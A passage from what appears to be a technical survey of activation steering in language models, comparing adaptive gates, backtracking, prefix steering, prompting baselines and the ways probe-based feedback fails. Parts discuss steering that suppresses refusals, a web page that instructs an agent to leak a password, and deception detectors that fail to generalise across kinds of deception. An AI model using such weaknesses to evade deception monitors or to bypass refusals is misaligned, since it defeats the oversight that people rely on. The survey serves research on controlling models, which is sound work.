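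To measure the side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues steered the models while they answered 200 instructions from AlpacaEval. These are the perplexities of the answers when the gates steered half of the tokens:

| Model and target | Unsteered | Random | CFP | CLABS | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 23.0 | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 21.4 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 36.9 |
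| Gemma, fear | 23.0 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama, sadness | 21.4 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 |

In the first row, steering every token raises perplexity by 18.2, steering half of them at random raises it by 7.2, and CLABS raises it by 0.9. The last two methods steer about the same number of tokens, so the difference between them comes from which tokens they steer.

The win rates follow a similar pattern. Each cell below gives the win rate against the unsteered model, first with GPT-5-mini as the judge and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

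| Model and target | Random | CFP | CLABS | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 50.1 / 52.3 | 57.1 / 56.4 | 56.2 / 55.6 | 43.2 / 44.9 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 50.6 / 52.6 | 57.0 / 56.0 | 56.3 / 55.4 | 43.1 / 45.6 |
| Gemma, fear | 40.7 / 44.7 | 46.9 / 46.8 | 44.6 / 46.2 | 38.4 / 39.6 |
| Llama, sadness | 42.4 / 45.0 | 47.5 / 47.9 | 47.1 / 47.6 | 39.0 / 41.2 |

Steering towards fear or sadness makes the answers less helpful, whichever gate is used. When Gemma was asked how to become an author while a fear vector acted on every token, it responded with worries that no one would read the book. With CLABS, it suggested entering contests.

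The win rates above 50% call for some caution. Base models often answer badly with or without steering, so the judges may often have been choosing between two poor answers. For example, when asked how US states got their names, Gemma generated the claim that the 13 original colonies were named after British monarchs, both without steering and with CFP. This is wrong for colonies such as Massachusetts and Connecticut.

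A high win rate can also mean that the steering did very little. At a budget of 20%, a gate based on the model's uncertainty won 58.6% of comparisons under GPT-5-mini, more than CFP or CLABS. But its effect on toxicity at small budgets was among the weakest.

### How much memory adds

A further experiment removed parts of CLABS to test what each contributed to reducing toxicity in Gemma. Half of the tokens were steered, and answers were at most 64 tokens long.

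| Gate | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | 8.4 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 |
| Past errors only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from reading the current activation. It raises the toxicity reduction from 0.12 to 0.21, and adding memory raises it by another 0.03. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three independent runs, that last difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. (The leaky average includes the current error too, so even the version with "past errors only" isn't completely blind to it.)

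Across both models, all the targets tested on AlpacaEval and budgets of 20%, 50% and 80%, CLABS had lower perplexity than CFP in all 12 cases. But CFP had the higher win rate in 20 of the 24 comparisons, with one tie. Most of these differences are small relative to the reported spread. Memory therefore seems to slightly improve fluency, and the strength of the effect when the budget is tight, but there is no sign that it makes the answers more useful.

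Both gates add little computation. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that CFP adds about a millionth of the computation in a forward pass, and CLABS needs only a few more scalar operations. At larger budgets, CFP is the better choice because it is simpler and performs about as well.

These results provide little evidence about long texts, where memory would probably matter most. The answers had at most 256 tokens, and CLABS's memory covered about five. A controller with a longer memory might do better in a conversation that changes slowly over thousands of tokens, but it would take longer to stop steering after the problem had passed.

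### Going back to rewrite the text

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), which, unlike CFP and CLABS, can change words that the model has already written. FASB reads the model's activations during generation. When it detects a problem, it deletes the last few tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering.

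The detector reads 24 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention steps. A small classifier on each head estimates whether the answer is going wrong, and FASB averages the estimates into a probability d. If d is above a threshold, FASB goes back ten tokens and steers the rest of the answer with strength αd. With α = 60, d = 0.5 gives a strength of 30.

FASB is a feedforward condition based on both the prompt and the unsteered beginning of the answer. It measures the state after every token until it finds a problem, and only then starts steering. From that point it keeps the strength constant and never checks the detector again. Changing the steering at one token would therefore not change the steering at any later token, so FASB isn't feedback in the sense used here.

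Cheng and colleagues tested several versions on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B Chat. The open-ended score is again truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The last column is the model's accuracy at picking the one correct answer from a list.

| Version | Open-ended score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| FASB | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Same strength for every flagged answer | 82.1 | 43.0 |
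| No backtracking | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
| Backtracking to the start of the answer | 81.6 | 48.8 |
| Finishing the answer before checking, then starting again | 82.0 | 50.7 |

Backtracking raises the open-ended score by 18 points. Adjusting the steering strength to the detector's reading helps on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones. FASB gives true answers more often than the unsteered model (93.9% against 66.8%) but informative answers less often (85.8% against 99.5%).

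On six other multiple-choice datasets, FASB raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose 33 points on choosing the right ending for a story but only 2 on MMLU.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after an error appears is too late, because FASB without backtracking scores lower than the unsteered model. But the unsteered score may not be comparable. The open-ended results were identical at detection thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that FASB hardly ever steered at those settings. It should then have scored about the same as the unsteered model, but it scored 54.9, mostly because only 84% of its answers were informative. If 54.9 is the right baseline, steering without backtracking improved the score by 7 points and full FASB by 26.

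FASB was also less selective than its description implies. At the threshold used for the main result, the detector flagged 407 answers, out of what the reported percentages suggest were 409. It flagged about three-quarters of them at the first check, after ten tokens, and going back ten tokens from there restarts the answer. FASB steered almost every answer, usually from the first word. When Cheng and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so that every answer triggered steering at the first check, the score was still 78.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from steering early, and choosing when to intervene adds only about two points.

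FASB needs little extra computation because it backtracks at most once, generating ten extra tokens per flagged answer, or 10% more for an answer of 100 tokens. Finishing the whole answer before checking it roughly doubles the computation for each answer that needs rewriting. A service that displays text as the model writes would also have to hold back the last ten tokens, or users would see words disappear.

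### Steering a robot as it moves

A robot also acts over time, and its sensors can measure its behaviour directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* presents CTRL-STEER, which is meant to make a robot arm move higher or faster. Its PID controller adjusts the activity of ten neurons according to the error in the arm's height or speed.

Without steering, the OpenVLA model completed 71.4% of its simulated tasks. A fixed coefficient of 20 lowered this to 27.4% when steering for height and 1.8% when steering for speed. In one task, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave. With the PID controller, the success rates were 71.0% for height and 72.5% for speed. The paper also attributes oscillation to fixed coefficients, but it reports only height, speed and task success, not how often oscillation occurred.

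However, the PID controller hardly changed the movement in these tasks. The target speed was 30 cm/s, but the average speed across the four sets of tasks was 14.3 cm/s with the controller and 14.2 cm/s without steering. A fixed coefficient of 5 gave an average of 14.4 cm/s and a success rate of 71.6%, so weaker constant steering preserved performance about as well as the controller did.

Results on another benchmark, BridgeData V2, are more favourable to feedback. Its height measure combines how far and how long the arm stayed above a set level. This rose from 39.2 without steering to 48.0 with a fixed coefficient of 20 and 47.3 with PID. The success rate was 40% without steering, 12.5% with the fixed coefficient and 46% with PID, so PID kept most of the height increase without lowering the success rate. PID had much less effect on speed, which rose from 16.9 cm/s without steering to 18.9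 with PID and 25.2 with the fixed coefficient. The benchmark did not include a weaker fixed coefficient, which might have offered a similar compromise.

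## Whether the gain comes from feedback or from steering less

In the robot experiments, a weaker fixed coefficient protected the success rate about as well as the PID controller did. Steering less could also explain much of the improvement in text, including better fluency. A method that reads the activation usually steers less in total than a constant vector because it skips inputs and tokens that don't need steering.

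We can use the three inputs with projections of −2, 1 and 4 to see how much this explanation accounts for. The behaviour again appears at a projection of 3, and we measure the amount of steering as the sum of the squared pushes, in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Total push | Cost | Inputs that show the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 5 | 15 | 75 | 3 |
| Push only as needed | 7 | 29 | 3 |
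| Constant push of 3.1 | 9.3 | 29 | 2 |
| Constant push of 2.3 | 7 | 16 | 2 |

A constant push of 3.1 lowers the figure from 75 to 29, as the adaptive rule does, without measuring anything, but it can't keep the behaviour in all three inputs. Papers usually compare the first two rows and credit the drop to the adaptive rule. A fair test would weaken the fixed method until its figure matches the adaptive rule's, then check how much of the behaviour is left.

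The last row shows that the result depends on which quantity is matched. With the same total push, the constant rule has a smaller sum of squared pushes than the adaptive one, because spreading a push evenly minimizes that sum. An adaptive method could therefore score worse on fluency in this comparison and still be the better method.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison between a fixed method and an adaptive one has five requirements:

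- The total push should be equal, summed over all steered tokens and layers.
- Both methods should use the same direction, since a better vector can improve any method.
- Both should act at the same layers.
- Both should get the same tuning effort, meaning the same number of settings tried on the same data with the same rule for choosing among them.
- Both should produce the same behavioural effect, so that the one with fewer side effects is the better one.

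An experiment can rarely satisfy both the first and last requirements, because two methods that steer equally strongly will have different effects if one applies its steering in better places. Researchers can match the strength and compare the effects, match the effects and compare the strength, or run each method at many strengths and compare the full curves of control against capability.

A stricter control would be to record the pushes a controller makes on one prompt and replay them on another. The amount, direction, layers and timing would stay the same, but the pushes would no longer respond to what the model is doing. Replaying them on the same prompt with fresh random sampling would isolate the effect of feedback, because the pushes would still suit the prompt but would not be adjusted to the new text. The closest existing test is the version of CLABS that steers with a constant probability,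 which matches the number of pushes but not their timing.

### Steering only the start of the answer

Prefix Steering, which Zhu and Zhu published in October 2026, takes the idea of steering less almost as far as it can go. It applies an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt and then stops. A longer version covers five positions, which are the last prompt token and the first four tokens of the answer. For a prefix of k positions, the strength is

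c(t) = c₀ if t < k, and 0 otherwise

where t = 0 is the last prompt token. Nothing here depends on the activation, so the method is open-loop.

One push can affect a long answer in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the steered position, and the push can change the first words, which then become context for the rest. In one example, after a single push, the model began its answer to a request for drug-synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

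Zhu and Zhu arrived at the method by asking when a push can imitate an extra word in the prompt. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, one from each token it attends to. Suppose the last prompt token has weight 1 and value 2, an added instruction token has weight 3 and value 6, and the other tokens together have weight 4 and value 1. The output with the instruction is

(1×2 + 3×6 + 4×1) / 8 = 3

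Without the instruction, steering could give the last prompt token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, and the output would again be (4×5 + 4×1) / 8 = 3. A steering push that matches the instruction's effect provably exists if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't show that steering is equivalent to prompting in a whole model. The match between steering and prompting also gets worse as the token doing the attending changes.

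A single stronger push can also replace many weak ones. If a later token attends equally to 128 positions, pushing one of them by 12.8 has roughly the same effect on the head's output as pushing each by 0.1. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the strength this rule predicted gave the closest match among those tried.

"Steering less" is hard to define because the total depends on how it is measured. Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. Steering one token at strength 10 adds less in total than steering 512 tokens at 0.1 (10 against 51), but its sum of squares is about twenty times larger. At strength 10, the vector also makes up nearly all of the steered activation. Steering only a short prefix therefore leaves most tokens unsteered, but it can still change the steered ones a lot.

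### Tests on four models and five tasks

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks. Three were refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. The other two were ending a maths solution with the answer in a box and ending it with the answer in plain text. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and with the accuracy of the maths answers for the last two. They steered either by adding a vector or with COAST, which sets the angle between the activation and the vector without changing the activation's length.

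Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it preserved more capability. Steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. The formatting results are the most surprising, because steering at the very start still influenced the format of the final line, even though the model may write a long solution before reaching it.

This comparison meets several of the requirements. Within each way of steering, the short and full versions used the same direction and layer. Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples to choose the strength for each version, picking the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability. But for added vectors, each strength they tried was ten times the one before, so the best strength for full steering could easily have fallen between two of them. This wide spacing probably hurt full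 steering more than the prefixes, because full steering repeats any error in strength at every token.

On OLMo 3 7B, they also compared short prefixes with constant steering, steering that weakens over the answer, and the adaptive policies DAS (Dynamic Activation Composition) and ACT. None of these consistently beat the short prefixes on both control and capability, though several gave stronger control on some tasks. One-token prefixes generally preserved more capability, while five-token prefixes gave more control.

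So steering without feedback can compete with methods that measure at every token, but the methods weren't tuned equally. The strengths for Prefix Steering were scaled to OLMo's activations, while DAS and ACT kept the settings from their original papers. Those settings, a maximum strength of 2 for DAS and a multiplier of 12 for ACT, could be too weak or too strong for this model. The decaying schedule also wasn't especially brief. It decayed exponentially with a time constant of 128 tokens, so over 512 tokens it added up to about 126 pushes at the starting strength, compared with one or five for the prefixes.

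DAS gives some indirect support for steering only a short prefix, because it concentrated the steering early in the answer.

Any method that soon stops steering also has an advantage on the capability tests. Steering a model towards politeness doesn't help it answer exam questions, so the less it is steered on them, the better. CAST would avoid the same harm by leaving exam questions unsteered, but Zhu and Zhu didn't include a method of that kind.

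### Why the choice of tokens can still matter

The experiments with CFP and CLABS seem to suggest the opposite. When both gates steered half of the tokens at the same strength, CLABS reduced toxicity twice as much as a constant steering probability did, so steering less can't explain the difference.

Both results can be true if steering some tokens changes behaviour much more than steering others. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. Steering the first token changes behaviour by 50 units, steering each of 20 drifting tokens changes it by 2, and steering each of the other 79 changes it by 0.2.

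| Tokens steered | Number | Behavioural change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 106 |
| A random half | 50 | 53 on average |
| The first, the 20 drifting and 29 others | 50 | 96 |
| The first only | 1 | 50 |

The informed gate has nearly twice the effect of the random gate at the same budget, but steering once at the start works almost as well as steering at 50 random tokens. Prefix Steering also chooses which tokens to steer, but it does so by position, without reading the activation.

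The two sets of experiments cover different tasks and budgets. A refusal often depends on the first few words, but a model continuing a toxic passage can write an insult in any sentence. Eshraghi and colleagues allowed continuations of up to 128 tokens, so even their smallest budget of 10% could cover about 13 tokens. They didn't test a gate that uses its whole budget at the start. Comparing a gate that steers only the first fifth of the tokens with CFP, CLABS and random gating at a 20% budget would answer much of the question.

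Their matched budgets also don't guarantee the same total push. After steering a token, Eshraghi and colleagues limit its projection onto the vector to between 0 and 40. When they steer Gemma towards fear with a strength of 30, a token with a projection of 5 gets the full push and moves to 35, while a token at 25 stops at 40 and gets a push of only 15. A second correction restores the activation's original length, which changes these figures somewhat. CFP picks tokens with low projections, so it probably pushes harder per steered token than a random gate does. This could explain part of its stronger effect, but it also makes the lower perplexity more impressive, since the informed gates may have achieved it while pushing harder.

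Even so, most of CLABS's advantage came from reading the current activation, and its memory of past errors added little.

### Where a short prefix may not be enough

Zhu and Zhu say that longer outputs and tasks that need control at several stages remain open cases. The formatting results show that steering early in the output can affect what the model writes much later, but the model had to satisfy only one fixed requirement and received no new input while it wrote.

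An agent that browses the web is a harder case, because it may start a task safely and then read a page with instructions to leak a password. Steering applied only before the agent's first word can't adjust to that page. Steering again each time the agent reads new text would help, and it still wouldn't need a sensor, because the software can trigger it whenever the text arrives.

Drift within a single answer leaves no such marker. If a cheerful letter turns gloomy in its tenth paragraph, a prefix has no mechanism for detecting the change. How soon the prefix's influence fades may depend on whether it persists in the model's internal state or only in the words already written, and the experiments don't distinguish between these. If it persists only in the words, a long passage in a different tone could weaken it.

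### Benchmarks that add a gate to the same method

Siu and colleagues' benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because it runs the same steering methods with and without a CAST-style condition. It covers 18 datasets and three models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It measures *effectiveness*, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5. It also measures *entanglement*, the typical size of the changes in behaviours that the method wasn't meant to affect.

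The comparison has three settings. The standard one excludes any combination of layer and strength that changes next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, which is a way of steering less. The second removes this limit and uses the most effective layer and strength. The third also removes the limit but steers only if the prompt meets the condition.

Removing the limit made steering more effective on refusal and hallucination, but it often more than doubled entanglement. In the refusal tests, which aimed to stop the model from refusing, adding the condition kept steering as effective as it was without the limit and brought entanglement back close to the standard level. Weakening a constant push didn't achieve both. Adding the condition was also usually the most effective setting for hallucination. One conditional method cut Gemma's errors on contradictory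 passages by 54.5%.

It did worse on bias because those prompts resembled the harmless instructions used for calibration, and the gate steered when it shouldn't have. Siu and colleagues also found that, even with the condition, steering Llama to stop contradicting its source text made it more biased and led it to refuse fewer harmful requests.

The same benchmark shows how easily tuning can decide a comparison. On refusal, two methods based on directional ablation achieved between 4.6 and 9.7 units of effectiveness per unit of entanglement, while contrastive activation addition achieved between 0 and 0.9. One of the ablation methods acts at every layer, which closes a loop across layers, so it would be tempting to credit feedback. But the additive methods used vectors of length 1 with strengths no larger than 3. Eshraghi and colleagues needed strengths of 30 to 35 on Gemma 2 2B, though only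 2.5 to 4 on Llama 3.1 8B. In the benchmark, activation addition scored 0.00 on Gemma and 0.90 on Llama, which is what one would expect if the cap left it too weak on Gemma. (The layers and vectors differ between the two projects, so this is only a rough check.)

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes a simpler comparison between setting one refusal feature to 12 for every prompt and doing so only when a classifier labels the prompt unsafe.

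| | No steering | Always | Only if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

The gate recovers nearly all of the 33 points lost on MMLU and still raises refusal of unsafe prompts by 28 points. It recovers the MMLU points by not steering exam questions, so the gain comes from steering less often and in the right places. The table doesn't include the obvious control, which is steering with a smaller constant value.

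These benchmarks can measure the effect of adding a condition, but not of feedback during generation. The condition checks only the prompt, and Siu and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per answer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steering methods on altered inputs and argues that control on clean prompts isn't enough, but all four methods it tests apply fixed directions. An independent test of A-LQR or CLABS under a common protocol would be more useful than another comparison of fixed vectors.

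### Prompting as a baseline

The simplest alternative to these methods is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and many steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the same kind of test, but the two papers disagree mainly about which direction to use, not when to apply it.

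In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested adding a concept separately from removing one. They used 60 concepts and the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, and a judge model scored the text. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing toxicity. Steering was much less effective on the instruction-tuned versions.

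Macocco and colleagues found that whenever steering successfully added a concept, fluency fell, partly because the text became repetitive. Linear AcT had the same trade-off, even though its push depends on the current activation. Their judge's fluency scores agreed better with the ratio of distinct words to total words than with perplexity.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested prompting. The table compares it with CFP when CFP steers half of the tokens. Win rates are against the unsteered model, first with GPT-5-mini as the judge and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

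| Model and target | Win rate, prompting | Win rate, CFP | Perplexity, prompting | Perplexity, CFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 42.4 / 46.3 | 57.1 / 56.4 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 44.3 / 47.1 | 57.0 / 56.0 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| Gemma, fear | 50.3 / 48.1 | 46.9 / 46.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama, sadness | 50.1 / 48.4 | 47.5 / 47.9 | 22.0 | 24.6 |

Prompting had lower perplexity in every row and higher win rates for the two emotions, but it changed the behaviour less than CFP and CLABS did, except at the smallest budgets. For instance, when asked for a sad continuation about somebody's score, the prompted model wrote about a perfect maths test and proud parents.

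Those were base models, which often ignore instructions. A chat model would probably follow the prompt better, and according to Macocco and colleagues it would also respond less to steering. So the advantage of a gate over a prompt could shrink or reverse in the models most people use.

In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. They suggest that the models already tended to box their answers, so a request for plain text had to counter that tendency. The tuning was again uneven, this time in favor of steering. They chose the layer and strength of added vectors from 36 combinations, while the whole prompt for politeness was "Respond politely and respectfully."

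## When the measured signal does not match the behaviour

A thermostat beside a fireplace lets the rest of the house go cold, because it controls only the temperature at its own sensor. Steering controllers have the same weakness. Their sensor is usually a projection, and they assume that when the projection reaches its setpoint, the text shows the behaviour. This assumption needs three things to be true:

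1. The direction represents the behaviour, so changing the projection changes the text.
2. The detector reads new inputs as accurately as the examples used to build it.
3. A reading still means the same thing after steering has changed the activations.

### On target, but the text still fails

Suppose someone builds a controller to make replies polite. The steering vector comes from polite letters and rude chat messages, so it picks up formality as well. Let politeness and formality be two directions at right angles, and let v be 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. For an activation with politeness P and formality F, the projection is

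v·x = 0.8P + 0.6F

The setpoint is 5, and a reply counts as polite if P is at least 4. The controller moves each activation along v until the projection is 5.

| Reply | P and F before | Projection | Controller's push | P after control | P after a fixed push of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Business letter | 1 and 7 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Legal notice | 1 and 10 | 6.8 | −1.8 | −0.4 | 4.4 |

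The business letter is rude, but so formal that its projection is already on target, so the controller leaves it unchanged. The legal notice's projection is above the target, so the controller lowers it and makes the notice ruder. A floor would have left the notice as rude as it was. The fixed push works in all three cases because it does not depend on the measured projection.

A controller that tracks the setpoint more closely makes this problem worse. A controller that closed only half of each gap would leave the legal notice at 0.3 instead of −0.4. The reading is the sum of a part that comes from the behaviour and a part, d, that comes from other features. Holding the reading at the setpoint therefore holds the behaviour's part at the setpoint minus d. An integral term can't remove d, because the measurement already includes d and the controller computes zero error.

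Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features can affect the projection in A-LQR, since feature directions aren't exactly at right angles. They found the approximation good enough for steering, and A-LQR's low average toxicity rates support this. However, A-LQR could still steer a few kinds of prompt wrongly without raising the average much. LiSeCo may have had this problem when Gemma wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish.

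### Does moving the projection change the text?

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places, such as Norlandia, and real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear detector separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet the model made up answers about 70% of the time. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it reduced refusals instead of increasing them.

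Galeone and colleagues got better results with another detection direction, which they built from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words. Adding it cut made-up answers to about 40%. They then rotated it 15 degrees towards a direction that produces refusals, and the rotated version raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions with subtle fabrications. It isn't clear how much the rotation helps, because they didn't try the unrotated direction on the same questions, and in an earlier test on 20 invented entities the rotation added only one refusal.

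Some methods, such as CAST and DSAS, read along one direction and push along another. For a controller with a setpoint, the angle between the two directions matters because it determines how much each push changes the reading. The output-weight detector and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12, so a push of 1 along one changes the reading along the other by only 0.12, and closing an error of 5 would take a push of about 42. For the difference in means, the similarity was −0.06, so every push would make the error slightly larger.

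Other experiments find that good detectors can be poor steering directions. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along directions that detect hallucinations, and corrected no errors at any of six strengths. This may be partly because recognising a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions that includes the difference in means. In all six main combinations it tested, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples lay and how well the vector steered.

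Vectors that steer about equally well can give different measurements of the same behaviour. The vectors that Braun and colleagues built with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so the projection onto one vector could be at its target value while the projection onto another was far from it.

For some behaviours, the same direction can be used both to measure the behaviour and to change it. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that separated plain JSON output from JSON wrapped in code fences, and adding it removed the fences on every query they tried. This is an easy case because the behaviour depends on which of two tokens the model writes first. Feedback is more likely to work for behaviours like this than for honesty.

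### Readings on new inputs

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour gets a higher reading than a random example without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. Three scored 1.00 on held-out examples like those in training. The best detector scored 0.99 on new scenarios where, as in training, only the system prompt made the answer deceptive. The best score was 0.71 on role-play scenarios where the answer itself was honest or deceptive.

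*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found larger failures in Gemma 3. These are the AUROC scores in the 27-billion-parameter model for three kinds of deception: giving false answers on instruction, deceiving while playing a role, and contradicting the model's own beliefs.

| Detector trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
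|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A detector that scores 0.15 is worse for control than no detector. It usually gives deceptive answers lower readings than honest ones, so a controller using it would push the honest answers harder. Retraining the detectors at the layer that suited the new data didn't help. The detectors failed less consistently on smaller models. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the role-play detector scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two kinds.

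AUROC also overstates how well a detector will work for feedback, because it measures only the order of the readings. If a new kind of input adds 3 to every reading, AUROC stays the same but the setpoint is wrong by 3. This kind of shift occurs with the assistant axis, where a threshold that fits English does not fit 30 other languages.

In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite instructions to lie. The detector separated these from honest examples just as well as it separated real lies. It therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or the model's response to that instruction, rather than whether the answer is false. A controller that used this signal might keep steering after the answers had become true, because the instruction would still be in the prompt.

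Steering directions can also fail on new inputs. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama to treat situations as high-stakes and had a judge model score its replies from 1 to 10. On prompts like those used to build the vector, the strongest push raised the score from 4.1 to 7.5. On real conversations, the same push raised it only from 1.7 to 2.4. The push adds the same amount to the projection at each steered layer in both cases, even though its effects on the text were very different. Each score is an average of only 24 replies, and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings. Similarly, Braun notes that steering consistently had smaller effects when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against a behaviour. Steering generalised best where the model showed the behaviour without it.

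All these shifts arise by accident, but people can also construct inputs that mislead activation detectors on purpose.

### Readings after steering

In an unsteered model, the projection and the behaviour are correlated because the same computation produces both. Steering along the direction raises the projection directly, whether or not the rest of that computation changes, so the projection can rise without a change in behaviour.

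*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear detectors to tell steered activations from unsteered ones, and their accuracy rose with the steering strength. A detector calibrated on unsteered text and then applied to a steered model is therefore reading activations that differ from its calibration data, and stronger steering makes the difference larger. Its readings may still be correct.

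Projections can mislead if natural activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved activations out of the region they ordinarily occupy, and following the curve produced more natural outputs. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, and we steer in a straight line from the day at (1, 0) to the day at (−1, 0). Halfway along, the activation is at (0, 0). Its horizontal projection is 0, the same as for a day at (0, 1), but it isn't close to any day. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that later layers handle such activations less reliably.

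Increasing the projection can reduce the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation for examples without the behaviour to the average for examples with it. On maths questions, a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy raised the judged sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.4 at this strength. At a strength of 2, the score fell back to near its starting level and the text was incoherent. A controller that increased the strength in response to the low score would move the model further from the intended behaviour.

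Feedback across layers is also harder because a push changes direction as it passes through the model. *Steering Awareness* found that, in a Gemma 2 9B model trained to report steering, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction by the last layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which uses vectors trained to improve reasoning, an early push soon became nearly orthogonal to the later layers' own steering vectors. A sensor at one of those layers would barely register the earlier push, so the controller would push again. This may be less of a problem for difference-in-means vectors, because their directions are more similar from layer to layer.

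DSAS fits its gates to unsteered activations, but during steering the later gates receive activations that earlier pushes have changed. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* notes that the later gates respond to those pushes and that it measured all its results with steering on. The gates lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that the mismatch doesn't ruin the method. However, these results don't show whether the gates were right on each input. A gate could close because an earlier push had moved the activation past the gate's boundary while the text was still toxic. Comparing the gate values with the toxicity of the finished text would test this.

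*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compared detector readings for different economic choices under steering. At every steering target, readings were higher for risky choices than for safe ones, and higher for accepting an offer than for rejecting it. Detectors can therefore still rank behaviour correctly under steering, at least when the model has only two options. This does not establish whether the reading that separates the two options stays the same after steering, which is a stricter requirement.

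### A model with corrections of its own

A different problem is that the model itself may undo some of the steering, as the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B suggest. Later layers may also do this without a visible restart. *MoRFI* (2026) reports that the best steering pushed features well past their levels in the model version it was meant to restore, and suggests that later layers correct such imprecise pushes. If so, the average of good examples is a poor setpoint.

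A controller with an integral term pushes harder when the model resists steering. Suppose the model cancels 60% of any push. A fixed push of 5 then has an effect of 2, while the controller raises its push to 12.5 to get an effect of 5. The sum of squared pushes rises from 25 to 156, which could make the text much worse. If the steering was useful, the user at least gets the behaviour. But if the resistance was correcting a real problem, such as steering that had pulled the model off the subject, the controller overrides that correction.

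This assumes that the sensor detects the resistance. McKenzie and colleagues steered layer 33 of 80, and a sensor at that layer can't detect how the next 47 layers change the effect of the steering, except through the words the model writes. The projection could be exactly on target even if the later layers cancelled the effect.

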